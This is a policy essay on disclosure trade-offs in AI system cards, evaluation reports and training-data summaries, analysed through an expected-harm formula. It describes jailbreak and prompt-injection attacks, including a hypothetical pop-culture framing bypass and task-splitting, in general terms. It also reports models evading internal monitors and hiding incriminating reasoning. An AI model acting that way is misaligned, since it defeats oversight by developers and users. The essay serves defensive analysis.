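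The same test works for documents. It compares an attacker who has read a system card with one who has not, but who has a search engine, other companies' cards and a few weeks to experiment.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that a publication adds little to what is already public, or that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise, twenty companies could each publish a harmless fragment, and an attacker could combine them. But a rule that ignores existing sources would have officials protecting information that anyone can look up. A sensible compromise is to count what is already public and cannot be recalled, and to give much less weight to what other companies might publish later, since their decisions may depend on the same rule.

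### A simple formula

These ideas fit into a short formula for the harm that a single weakness is likely to cause:

**Expected harm = a × q × T × L**

The expected harm from a weakness is *a* × *q* × *T* × *L*, where *a* is the number of attack attempts per day, *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *T* is the number of days the weakness stays open, and *L* is the loss from each success. Publication may raise *a*, because more people hear of the weakness, and *q*, because attackers learn how to exploit it. It may lower *T*, because more people work on a fix and the developer is under pressure to finish it. Publication reduces expected harm if the product falls.

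The numbers in the following table are invented. Every row has 10 attempts a day except the last, which has 20, and each successful attempt causes a loss of $10,000.

| Case | a | q | T | Successful attacks | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | 10 | 1% | 300 days | 30 | $300,000 |
| Published, fixed quickly | 10 | 5% | 30 days | 15 | $150,000 |
| Published, no fix possible | 10 | 5% | 300 days | 150 | $1,500,000 |
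| Published, fixed quickly, more attackers | 20 | 5% | 30 days | 30 | $300,000 |

In the second row, each attempt is five times as likely to succeed, but the weakness is open for a tenth of the time, so the harm halves. If no fix is possible, publication gives attackers the same advantage without helping defenders, so the harm rises fivefold. Even with a quick fix, the benefit is fragile. It disappears if the publicity also doubles the number of attempts, as in the last row.

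With *a* and *L* fixed and a fivefold rise in *q*, publication helps only if the fix arrives within 60 days. The deadline is much later if many attackers already know about the weakness. Suppose that 80% of attempts come from people who know of it and succeed 5% of the time, while the rest succeed 1% of the time. The average chance of success is then 4.2% before publication and 5% after it, so publication is worthwhile if the fix arrives within about 250 days. Shostack's point about the underground market matters so much because two officials who disagree only about what criminals already know could reach opposite decisions.

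Telling only the developer about a weakness can lead to fewer successful attacks than either silence or immediate publication. If the chance of success stays at 1% and the developer takes 90 days to fix the weakness, attackers succeed 9 times, compared with 15 under immediate publication (second row). But if the developer feels no pressure and takes more than 150 days, immediate publication would have been better. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* cites work by Arora, Telang and Xu that derives the best delay before publishing a software weakness, during which the vendor is expected to write a patch.

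Nobody has good public estimates of most of these quantities for AI. For the worst dangers, such as a biological attack, *L* is so large that a change in *q* too small to measure could outweigh every other consideration. The formula is mainly useful for finding out what people disagree about. An official who wants to withhold a passage should be able to say which term publication would raise, and a critic should be able to say who would lower *T* and how.

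### Why the open-source comparison fails

Supporters of open AI models often borrow the argument from open-source software that enough independent readers will spot every bug. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue that this reasoning mostly fails for "fully transparent" language models, whose developers publish the weights, training data and training code. The Swiss model Apertus is an example.

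A user who distrusts a program can rebuild it from the published code and compare the two versions bit by bit. Retraining a language model to check it costs a great deal, and because training is partly random, the same code and data will almost never give the same weights twice. Even a sceptic who could afford it could not easily show that the developer had secretly used different code or data. Researchers have verified the training of a model with one billion parameters, but the method is not yet efficient enough for the most advanced models. Another method runs the training on secure hardware that signs a record of the code, data and weights. This has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and the user has to trust the chip maker instead of the developer.

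Weights are also much harder to read than code. Programmers usually try to keep code simple enough for others to review, but a model's weights have no clear link to its behaviour, and its training data is too large for anyone to inspect closely. A malicious developer could therefore hide a backdoor (a harmful behaviour set off by a secret trigger) with a fair chance that no reader would find it. However, low readability also makes the backdoor's effects harder for the developer to predict.

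The greatest difficulty is repair. A software patch often changes only a few lines, and the maker can send it out automatically. Fine-tuning a model to remove a flaw is unreliable and sometimes only makes the flaw harder to detect. Zingg and colleagues think only retraining from scratch can remove a flaw with certainty, and few developers will pay for that every time a new one is found. Even retraining cannot guarantee that a model will produce only safe outputs.

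Software patches and model repairs also protect different people. Someone who patches their computer protects themselves and leaves attackers with one fewer target. If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, the victims may never have used the model. The attacker has no reason to install a safer version, and honest users who install it don't protect anyone from him. If the model is open-weight and the developer releases a repaired version after 30 days, the attacker can keep the old copy, so for him *T* continues past day 30 until the old model is no longer worth using or society has built some other defence.

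Publishing the weights raises *q*. Attackers who can see the weights can use methods that work better than attacks made without them, and anyone can cheaply fine-tune a model to stop refusing. Zingg and colleagues also cite some evidence that knowing how the guardrails work makes attacks more successful, and they think published training data could help an attacker choose where to probe. They conclude that "the scale tips in favor of the adversary".

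How far the balance tips is uncertain. The paper acknowledges that attackers already succeed against many models without access to the weights, so *q* may be rising from a high starting point. It calls for research to measure how much each type of openness adds to the risk. It also grants that training code, like other software, benefits from having many readers, and it denies both that more transparency is always better and that closed models are always safer.

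This argument is strongest for published weights. But the transparency laws mainly require documents, and many of the models in question run only on servers the developer controls. The developer can therefore change a filter for every user at once, limit request rates, and cut off abusive accounts. The flaw may remain in the model, but these measures make it harder for attackers to reach, so *T* falls in practice. Describing a weakness in such a filter is therefore more like disclosing a website flaw than publishing a centrifuge blueprint.

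### The case against obscurity

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that AI companies are repeating arguments that software companies lost decades ago. They concede that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, and call this idea "in a technical sense correct", but they worry that a company that relies on secrecy may neglect other defences.

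Software companies used to respond to reports of flaws with legal threats and attacks on researchers' reputations, but many now pay for such reports. The US standards agency NIST goes further when it chooses new encryption methods, requiring submitters to publish full descriptions so that anyone can try to break them. In AI, by contrast, Hall and colleagues found that some companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that some researchers had been told to redact parts of their findings. Software security went through the same stage, and Hall and colleagues argue that researchers will not go away if they are neglected.

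Their main case study is anonymisation, the removal of identifying details from data about people. Organisations once published "anonymised" census records, Netflix viewing histories and student data, believing this was safe. Some experts doubted it early on, but practice changed only after researchers showed that they could identify people in the data. This research led to differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a dataset can reveal about any one person. It also made organisations less willing to publish such data.

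Hall and colleagues want AI developers to adopt another practice from security, the threat model, which is a statement of what a system does and does not protect against. They find that AI researchers write a lot about the dangers their systems protect against and too little about those they don't. Ideally, a reader who thought of a new danger could quickly check whether the developer had claimed to guard against it.

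They favour telling the developer about flaws first and the public later, and do not ask companies to publish everything. They also admit that AI differs from software in several ways. Publishing training data can expose private information, and publishing the measure a system is trained to maximise can make it easier to game. They mention, but do not pursue, the view that flaws in AI may be so hard to fix that biosecurity is a better comparison than software.

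### Where the two papers disagree

Much of the papers' apparent disagreement comes from their different subjects. Hall and colleagues mainly defend outside scrutiny and publishing its findings, while Zingg and colleagues mainly ask whether releasing a whole model makes its users safer. A person could, without contradiction, want companies to publish their filters' failures and keep their models' weights secret.

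The anonymisation case supports that combination. Publishing the attacks did a lot of good because organisations learned to stop relying on a bad defence, but publishing the datasets did harm that, as Hall and colleagues note, nobody could undo. In AI, the research on attacks corresponds to an evaluation report, and the datasets to the weights.

The two papers seem to disagree about flaws that nobody can fix. Hall and colleagues report that security researchers widely believe public disclosure should eventually happen and generally improves security. For software, the timing of publication depends on a patch or a deadline. If a model's flaw has no robust repair, the patch may never arrive, and publishing at the deadline without one helps attackers, as in the worst row of the table. By the reasoning of Zingg and colleagues, a complete list of what a safeguard does not cover could be a guide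 to getting past it.

Hall and colleagues could answer that "no fix" often means no easy fix. Nobody perfected anonymisation, but organisations could stop publishing the data. Similarly, a developer that cannot repair a model can restrict who uses it, switch off a feature or withdraw it, and may do so only under public pressure. This answer is persuasive for a model on the developer's own servers but fails for weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, so a developer should settle the question before releasing them.

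Hall and colleagues also disagree with Zingg and colleagues about misuse. They compare it, with some caution, to criminals' use of encrypted messaging, which security researchers accept because the same technology protects dissidents and journalists. But encryption protects its users directly, whereas a jailbreak for weapons advice protects nobody, and the defensive value of publishing it depends almost entirely on whether someone can respond. Zingg and colleagues have the better argument on this narrower point. The encryption comparison better fits a model's general abilities, which have many protective uses.

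### What the formula leaves out

The formula starts with a weakness that already exists, so it leaves out how publication affects the number of weaknesses a developer creates. A company that expects outsiders to read its test results may test more carefully or delay a release. *Position* suggests that having to document child-safety measures gives developers a natural time to assess them, but adds that developers can still release a model that has none. Deterrence also depends on a real chance of being caught. Zingg and colleagues doubt that publishing weights and data does much to deter a dishonest developer when so few people could detect the dishonesty. An employee or auditor can check whether a filter was running, which makes a false statement about it easier to expose, so documents may deter carelessness better than weights do.

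If publicity led a developer to ship half as many weaknesses, total harm would halve even before anyone fixed anything. That could justify publishing some details that look harmful when judged individually, but it could equally justify showing them to a regulator with the power and will to punish carelessness.

Public trust is missing as well. Hall and colleagues point out that people cannot always refuse to deal with an AI system, because an employer or a government may choose it for them, and that most people could not evaluate it anyway. People instead rely on "public trust mechanisms" such as certification, regulation and professional standards, which need evidence to work. But trust is valuable only when the system deserves it. Zingg and colleagues warn that openness can create a false sense of security, and that a government's approval of a model could do the same if auditors cannot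 connect the weights they inspected with the data and code they were shown.

Finally, the formula covers only one weakness at one company, but the lessons often apply to other companies too. Anthropic found its own test intrusions only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Much of what researchers know about attacking and defending closed models came from experiments on open-weight ones. Attackers benefit too, since an attack developed on one model's weights sometimes works on other companies' models. Whether publication helps the industry therefore depends partly on how many other developers have the same weakness and how quickly they can respond. If most of them can respond quickly, privately warning them all before publication would provide much of the benefit at a lower risk.

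## What system cards and evaluation reports give an attacker

System cards and evaluation reports can help an attacker because they describe a model's safeguards, show how good it is at dangerous tasks, and sometimes include the questions its developer tested it on. Most attackers can also open an account and test the model themselves, so publishing a fact adds less risk if they could easily discover it that way.

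### Descriptions of safeguards

A developer can describe a filter in one sentence or in enough detail for a reader to rebuild it. The table lists descriptions from least to most detailed.

| Published detail | What an attacker learns | Could he learn it by probing? | Cost of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter exists and covers biology | Some requests will fail | Yes, within minutes | Customers and regulators cannot tell whether the model has any protection |
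| General design, such as a classifier followed by a second model | What sort of attack might work | Partly | Outside experts cannot criticise the design |
| Permitted and blocked topics | Where the border lies | Mostly, but he may be banned | Honest users cannot plan their work |
| Failure rate in tests | Whether persistence is likely to pay | Only with many attempts | Nobody outside can judge how well the filter works |
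| Kind of attack that got through | Where to search | Sometimes, after a long search | Other developers do not check for the same weakness |
| Score at which the filter blocks | How much he must change a request | Slowly and roughly | Small, except for auditors |
| Test prompts that succeeded | A working attack, if the weakness is still open | This is what he is probing for | Nobody outside can repeat the test |

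Attackers can probe some filters very quickly. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5, for example, react to biology, cyberattacks and the development of frontier models. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, a user who triggers one is visibly switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attackers therefore learn whether each attempt passed, even if Anthropic publishes nothing.

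Anthropic could deny the attacker that signal by hiding the intervention, as it briefly planned to do for some requests about frontier model development. It dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after a very hostile reaction. Honest users who set off the safeguard by accident would have received worse answers without knowing why. They could object in time only because Anthropic had described the plan in the system card.

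Other disclosures reveal a weakness. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. It also found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai app improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An attacker might conclude that he should pretend to have permission and look for products without those instructions. But he would probably have tried pretending anyway, since false claims of authority are a standard trick in fraud. A company that builds a product on the model can respond by writing its own safety instructions and checking users' permissions outside the model.

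Publication probably helps defenders more in this case, though less than it could. The card is over 200 pages long, so some of the companies that need the warning will never find it, while a motivated attacker can have an AI model search the whole document.

### Attackers who know the defence

Recent research suggests that attackers do much better when they can tailor an attack to a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences' designers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

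The paper is some evidence for keeping designs secret, but it does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because the attackers had skill, computing power and many attempts as well as knowledge of how the defences worked. A criminal with the same resources and no description might have done nearly as well. The paper also gives a reason for openness, because the original tests had made weak defences look strong.

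OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers both simple and adaptive attacks. In one test, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that AI attackers had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one style of attack. In the other test, attackers could read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI allowed them *n* attempts and counted Astra as successful only if it resisted all of them.

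The budget matters because small failure rates add up. If a model resists each attempt with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

**1 − rⁿ**

OpenAI reports that its models' resistance to indirect prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads) rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. Over 100 independent attempts, an attacker's chance of at least one success would fall from about 98% to 19%. Over 1,000 attempts, it would still be about 88% against Astra. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and developers can ban them, so these figures are only illustrative. But a patient attacker can do the same calculation to decide whether to persist, and a customer needs that calculation to decide whether an agent should read untrusted web pages.

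OpenAI describes how it made the jailbreak prompts but does not print them with the results. This is a reasonable limit on disclosure for a model in use, because readers can see that the test included unfamiliar and adaptive attackers, but a reader who wants to misuse the model still has to find a prompt that works.

### Hiding the reasoning text

Many models write a chain of thought, text in which they reason before answering. A developer can show users the whole text, a summary or nothing. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users summaries. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, and thought this would work only if it did not train the model to make the text look acceptable. The raw text might therefore contain things that users should not see. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, so this is another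 decision with both security and commercial motives.

The full text of a model's reasoning could give an attacker more than ordinary probing would. A refusal shows only that an attempt failed, while the reasoning may show why. The reasoning may also contain harmful details that the model leaves out of its answer. *H-CoT*, a 2025 paper by Kuo and colleagues, found that attackers could exploit the safety reasoning that models displayed to make them refuse far less often. The text is also good material for a rival developer to train a copy of the model.

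When developers show only summaries of a model's reasoning, users cannot check how it reached an answer, and researchers cannot properly test findings about the reasoning itself. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra also sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks when OpenAI told it to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. These results are an important warning that people may not be able to supervise AI models by reading their reasoning.

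Developers can publish excerpts instead. Six days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI added examples of reasoning it had flagged as being about how graders or monitors would judge the model. The examples make the category easier to understand, but because OpenAI chose them, they are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is or whether OpenAI classified the rest correctly.

Showing the text is also a workable policy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives companies a point for making a model's intermediate text available to users, and Anthropic earned it for Claude 4. A company that hides the text for security reasons should therefore be able to explain what makes its model different.

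### What misusers and thieves learn from capability results

System cards sometimes help criminals find a model that is good at their task and lightly guarded. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, and that its safeguards were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It added that both Opus models were more capable than Sonnet 5, so a reader can infer that they offer an attacker more under similar safeguards.

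An attacker could make nearly the same comparison by giving each model a few harmless programming exercises. Regulators need the comparison to judge whether the safeguards match the danger. If Anthropic had left it out, they would have seen that Sonnet 5 had weaker safeguards than Mythos 5, but not why.

Developers also reveal which models are powerful by how they sell them. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology research and says that only vetted organisations can use it. Anyone can infer from this restriction that the model is worth getting hold of. Removing the test scores from the model's system card would hide very little from a criminal, but it would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the restriction is justified.

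An unreleased model is different because outsiders cannot probe it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the model having "critical" cyber capabilities. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the announcement that OpenAI held an unusually valuable set of weights. Rival developers could learn that such capabilities were achievable, an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

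The same announcement gave defenders time to prepare. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets the Critical threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A security team that hears of such capabilities before release can speed up its patching, disconnect old systems and ask for access to the model for defensive work.

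A sensible developer would secure the weights before making such an announcement, even if this took a few days. OpenAI reports that it encrypted the saved copies of Astra and tightened access to them. Companies can describe such protection in general terms without helping thieves, and 8 of the 13 companies in the index published a description. An earlier study of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration found that 11 had published nothing about how they protect weights by the end of 2024.

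Warnings about biology help defenders less because there is less they can do quickly. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers more carefully, and governments can stockpile treatments, but nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in a week, as they might with software. The rating also gives an attacker little, since it contains no biological information and Anthropic restricts the help an attacker would need. It is mainly useful to outsiders, who can ask whether the safeguards are adequate for a model at that level.

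### Two cards from the same week

Anthropic and OpenAI published their system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Astra two days apart in September 2026. Both companies tested cyber abilities and attacks on safeguards, but readers can't easily compare the results.

Anthropic placed its model in the lower of its two cyber tiers, while OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Astra may be far more dangerous, but the labels alone cannot establish this because each company wrote its own scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the rules behind such scales at twelve companies. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Outsiders often cannot apply these definitions, even when they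 have a model's evaluation scores.

The companies' jailbreak tests also measured different things. OpenAI attacked the model without the classifiers that protect it in actual use. It acknowledges that this tests only one layer of its defences, so the results do not show how often an attacker would get past the whole system. Anthropic reported outside testing of Fable with its filters on, including the task-splitting attacks, and said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Without cyber scores for Fable itself, readers cannot measure how much the filters reduce the model's usefulness to an attacker.

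These gaps seem to hinder honest readers more than criminals, who can try both products. A few standard measurements would help, such as the success rate of attacks on the full system over a fixed number of attempts. Publishing that rate would show how hard an attack is without explaining how to do it.

Transparency scores do not capture this problem well, since two reports can evidently cover the same list of questions and still be hard to compare. The index gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same scores for their 2025 models on disclosing risks (60%) and on disclosing safeguards within the model (80%). Overall, Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did except two, for a bug bounty covering the model and a policy on keeping and deleting data, and it earned some that OpenAI did not.

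Detailed results at least allow outsiders to examine a developer's reasoning. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* noted that, as far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated CB-2 test in May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8. Readers can therefore ask whether tests from May were still hard enough for a more capable model in September. Outsiders could not have raised this question if Anthropic had published only "below CB-2", and the added detail gave an attacker almost no extra help.

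### Withheld test questions

The questions in a test can be more dangerous than the score. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 322 questions on practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities, even with access to the internet. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Götting and colleagues have not published the full set of questions.

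Evaluators have good reason to withhold the questions and answers they use to test models on laboratory work. Amateurs often fail at this work because they lack practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, and a question about why an experiment went wrong may contain some of it. An answer key would be a troubleshooting guide. An attacker can ask a chatbot the same question, but an amateur cannot tell whether its answer is right, whereas experts have already checked the answers in the key.

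Developers also withhold questions because published ones tend to end up in training data, and a model may then score well because it has seen the answers. Developers of mathematics tests keep questions private for this reason too, although their questions are harmless. Developers who say a test is private "for security" may therefore also be protecting the validity of its scores, but only the security risk would justify keeping the questions secret after they have stopped using the test.

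Keeping the questions secret makes the score hard to check. Anthropic used the virology test when it assessed Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for CB-1, and credited the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, with contributing to that evaluation. Most readers cannot repeat it, so they have to trust the few organisations that have the questions. They also cannot see whether the questions are clear, whether the official answers are correct, or whether a high score means that the model would help in a real laboratory.

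The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) avoids this problem by publishing safer questions. The Center for AI Safety and its partners released it in 2024, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They chose knowledge related to dangerous work and removed sensitive material before publication. Anyone can run the test and inspect the questions, which makes WMDP easier to check than the virology test. But it is weaker evidence of danger, because a model could do well on it and still be little help with a weapon, and developers may train on the questions, by accident or otherwise.

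Some tests replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones that need similar skills. In the September card, Anthropic lists two automated tests for CB-2, one on designing RNA sequences and one on predicting whether altered versions of a virus shell will package properly. The shell belongs to AAV, a virus used in gene therapy that is not known to cause disease. In principle, a developer could publish much more about such a test than about one on a lethal virus, but readers would have to judge how well skill at the harmless task predicts skill at the dangerous one.

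*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the United States it is illegal to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on purpose, even to test a model's safeguards. Standard test sets do not exist, because it would be illegal for developers to have them. Developers report that they either test related concepts that are legal or avoid testing for CSAM.

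Kale and colleagues worried that an image model might combine innocent pictures of children with adult pornography, even if its training data contained no abuse. To study this with harmless material, they trained models on photographs of people with blonde hair and people with eyeglasses, but none with both. The models could still produce blondes with eyeglasses. With 750 photographs of eyeglasses in the training data, about 0.1% of the generated images showed the combination; with 1,000, the figure was 1.5%. Any research group can repeat this experiment legally. It supports the general worry that models can combine things they learned separately, but it can't show whether a particular commercial product is safe.

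### How much secrecy does security explain?

Security is only part of the reason developers' tests are hard to repeat. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that 4 of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models' risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce, which under the index's rules means releasing the code and prompts. None of the companies published reproducible tests of their models' safeguards.

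Those figures are weak evidence that companies were protecting security, even though the prompts for a weapons test can be dangerous, because the companies were almost as secretive about ordinary abilities. Twelve of them published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released what others would need to reproduce them. Many capability tests cover subjects such as mathematics and programming, where the prompts would be no use to a terrorist. Commercial secrecy, fear of contaminated tests and lack of effort are more likely explanations there than security. For risk results, the index also suggests that companies may fear lawsuits.

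IBM's example shows that full disclosure is possible for some models, but not that every developer could publish its risk tests safely. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a risk test for a small model probably contains less that would help an expert attacker. The scores also describe models from 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and they don't show how much of its biology tests a frontier developer could release.

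*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that developers leave out harmless details. It presents a tool that collects public test results, about 102,000 from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and shows what is missing from each. For 96.5% of these results, the report lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's answers are). Where a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same test, the outside groups supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied none.

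Publishing the temperature setting, the number of attempts per question, the scoring rule or the answer length allowed gives an attacker nothing. A developer could publish all of these for the virology test while keeping every question private. Reuel and colleagues also trace each score to the exact benchmark, subset and measure behind it, so readers do not mistake a result on one part of a test for a result on the whole.

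These details matter because most scores have only one source. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A virology score that only the developer has reported could therefore be wrong by a meaningful amount, even if the developer is honest. One remedy is to let a third-party evaluator test the model on the private questions and publish its own score with the settings it used.

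The tool has separate displays for researchers and for people working on policy, which help readers find what they need among many results. Neither display restricts access, so an attacker can open both.

### Models without documented safeguards

Kale and colleagues warn that model cards and system cards can lead offenders to unprotected models. They examined the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators and found that nine had a card of either kind. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 reported evaluations concerning children, explicit content and CSAM. The card for DALL-E 3 covered explicit content in general, and the other six covered none of these subjects. Midjourney, Grok Imagine and three other products had no card.

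An offender could look for models whose cards don't mention safeguards and try those first. This would be an unreliable guide because, as Kale and colleagues point out, a company may have safeguards that it has not documented. They also report that most AI-generated abusive material and the models made for it already come from open-source models. Offenders also share methods with each other. For now, cards probably add little to what the most active offenders know.

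The risk could grow if laws required developers to disclose whether they filtered CSAM out of their training data, as Kale and colleagues recommend. An honest "no" would help regulators and platforms that host models, but it would also help offenders more than today's ambiguous silence does. Hiding the answer, however, would leave the model just as easy to misuse once someone discovered that the data was unfiltered.

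It makes more sense to stop developers from releasing the model without safeguards. If release depended on having them, the public card could confirm that the model met a required standard, and a regulator could see the developer's negative answers before release. Kale and colleagues caution that such a standard would be hard to write, because loose rules lead to vague disclosures and narrow ones soon go out of date.

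### Can developers publish designs but not exploits?

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes that system cards be continually updated records of the hazards a developer has found and fixed in each version. Each hazard would have its own identifier, like the CVE numbers that identify software flaws. To keep the cards from becoming guides for attackers, the paper proposes a general rule of "open design and closed exploit details". Developers would publish the system's design, their testing methods and a general account of hazards, but would share test prompts, filter thresholds and methods of bypassing safeguards only through trusted channels.

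The rule works well for thresholds and prompts. Both are easy to recognise and, judging by the table at the start of this section, most readers lose little without the thresholds. But a developer could still publish the thresholds by accident. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want software to fill in the card automatically from records that include the guardrails' thresholds. They suggest producing separate internal and public versions. Someone would have to choose which fields go in the public version, and a mistake would recur in every release until somebody noticed.

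Deciding how much to disclose is much harder for the kind of attack that succeeded. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe a hypothetical health chatbot that users get to produce dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer fixes the problem and adds the entry "Model safety bypass via social/pop-culture framing" to the card. Although the entry doesn't include a prompt, almost anyone who read it could write one that uses this framing.

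Describing a flaw can help an attacker more with an AI model than with conventional software. An attacker who reads that a program mishandles certain image files still has technical work to do, although AI models are making that work faster. A jailbreak may be just a way of phrasing a question, in which case a clear description of it is close to being the exploit. A vaguer description, such as "improved handling of medical questions", would be safer but would not help another developer find the same problem.

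Anthropic faced this choice with the task-splitting attack on Fable. *Blueprints of Trust* recommends that developers publish general accounts of hazards but not bypass methods, and a description of this attack could count as either. Anthropic was probably right to describe the approach without the transcripts, because splitting a task is an obvious idea and the hard part is making the pieces look innocent. The same amount of detail about the celebrity trick would have revealed nearly the whole method.

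A better test is how much work an attacker would still have to do after reading the description. If that work would take weeks, the developer can usually publish. If it would take minutes, the developer should first fix the weakness and privately warn others whose models may share it. In the chatbot example, the developer fixed the weakness before publishing, but the same trick might work on competitors' products. It might also work again on the original chatbot if the fix covered only the celebrities the developer had thought of.

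Trusted channels also have limits, because every customer needs to know about the weakness. A hospital that uses the chatbot, for example, needs to know so that it can have a nurse check certain answers. A channel that reached every customer would soon include someone who had signed up to read the warnings. Developers can keep prompts and thresholds within a small group of testers, but they should write any warning meant for thousands of customers assuming that attackers will see it.

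## Training data documentation

The European Union and California require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for copyright holders, consumers and people whose personal information may be in the data, so the rules cover many more models than the safety laws do. A summary can also help attackers learn where to plant false material or what the developer tried to keep out.

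### What the rules ask for

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including open-source models, to publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Since January 2026, California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), usually called AB 2013, has required a public web page on twelve subjects for any generative AI system released since 2022, whatever the developer's size. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

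| Subject | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three broad bands for each type, such as text or images | Number of data points, in ranges or estimates |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, general description of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Private datasets | Whether any are licensed; names of others only if already publicly known | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
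| Scraped websites | Crawler names, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | No separate item |
| Personal data | Which of the developer's services supplied user data | Whether there is personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if on the market | Whether the developer used any |
| Cleaning | General description of how the developer removed illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why |

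The EU's most specific requirement is for domain names. A developer that took material from ten million domains would have to list a million of them (10%), many belonging to small sites. Small companies only have to list 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Developers don't have to list individual pages or works, or disclose the exact mix of sources.

The Commission's form protects confidentiality by asking for less detail about more sensitive sources. For licensed data, a developer only has to disclose that it has some and what type it is, such as text or images. The Commission explains this balance in terms of protecting trade secrets and business information, not guarding against attackers. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), developers give fuller documentation to the AI Office on request, and some of it to companies that build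 products on the model.

Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no redaction clause. It requires a "high-level summary" but does not specify how detailed the summary must be, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. It also has no enforcement provision of its own, so the Attorney General would probably have to use the state's unfair competition law. A developer can therefore protect a secret by writing a vague summary, without marking that anything was left out.

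### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The form asks for a list of domain names and gives "example.com" as a sample entry, but OpenAI describes kinds of site instead, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". That answer looks hard to defend, although OpenAI could point out that the Commission's notice refers to a "summarised narrative form". The AI Office can order corrections and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

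OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long, covers all the company's systems together and names no datasets. According to this summary, OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018. The Astra summary dates the crawled data from about March 2013, before OpenAI existed. The earlier date may be when some of the material was created, but readers can't tell.

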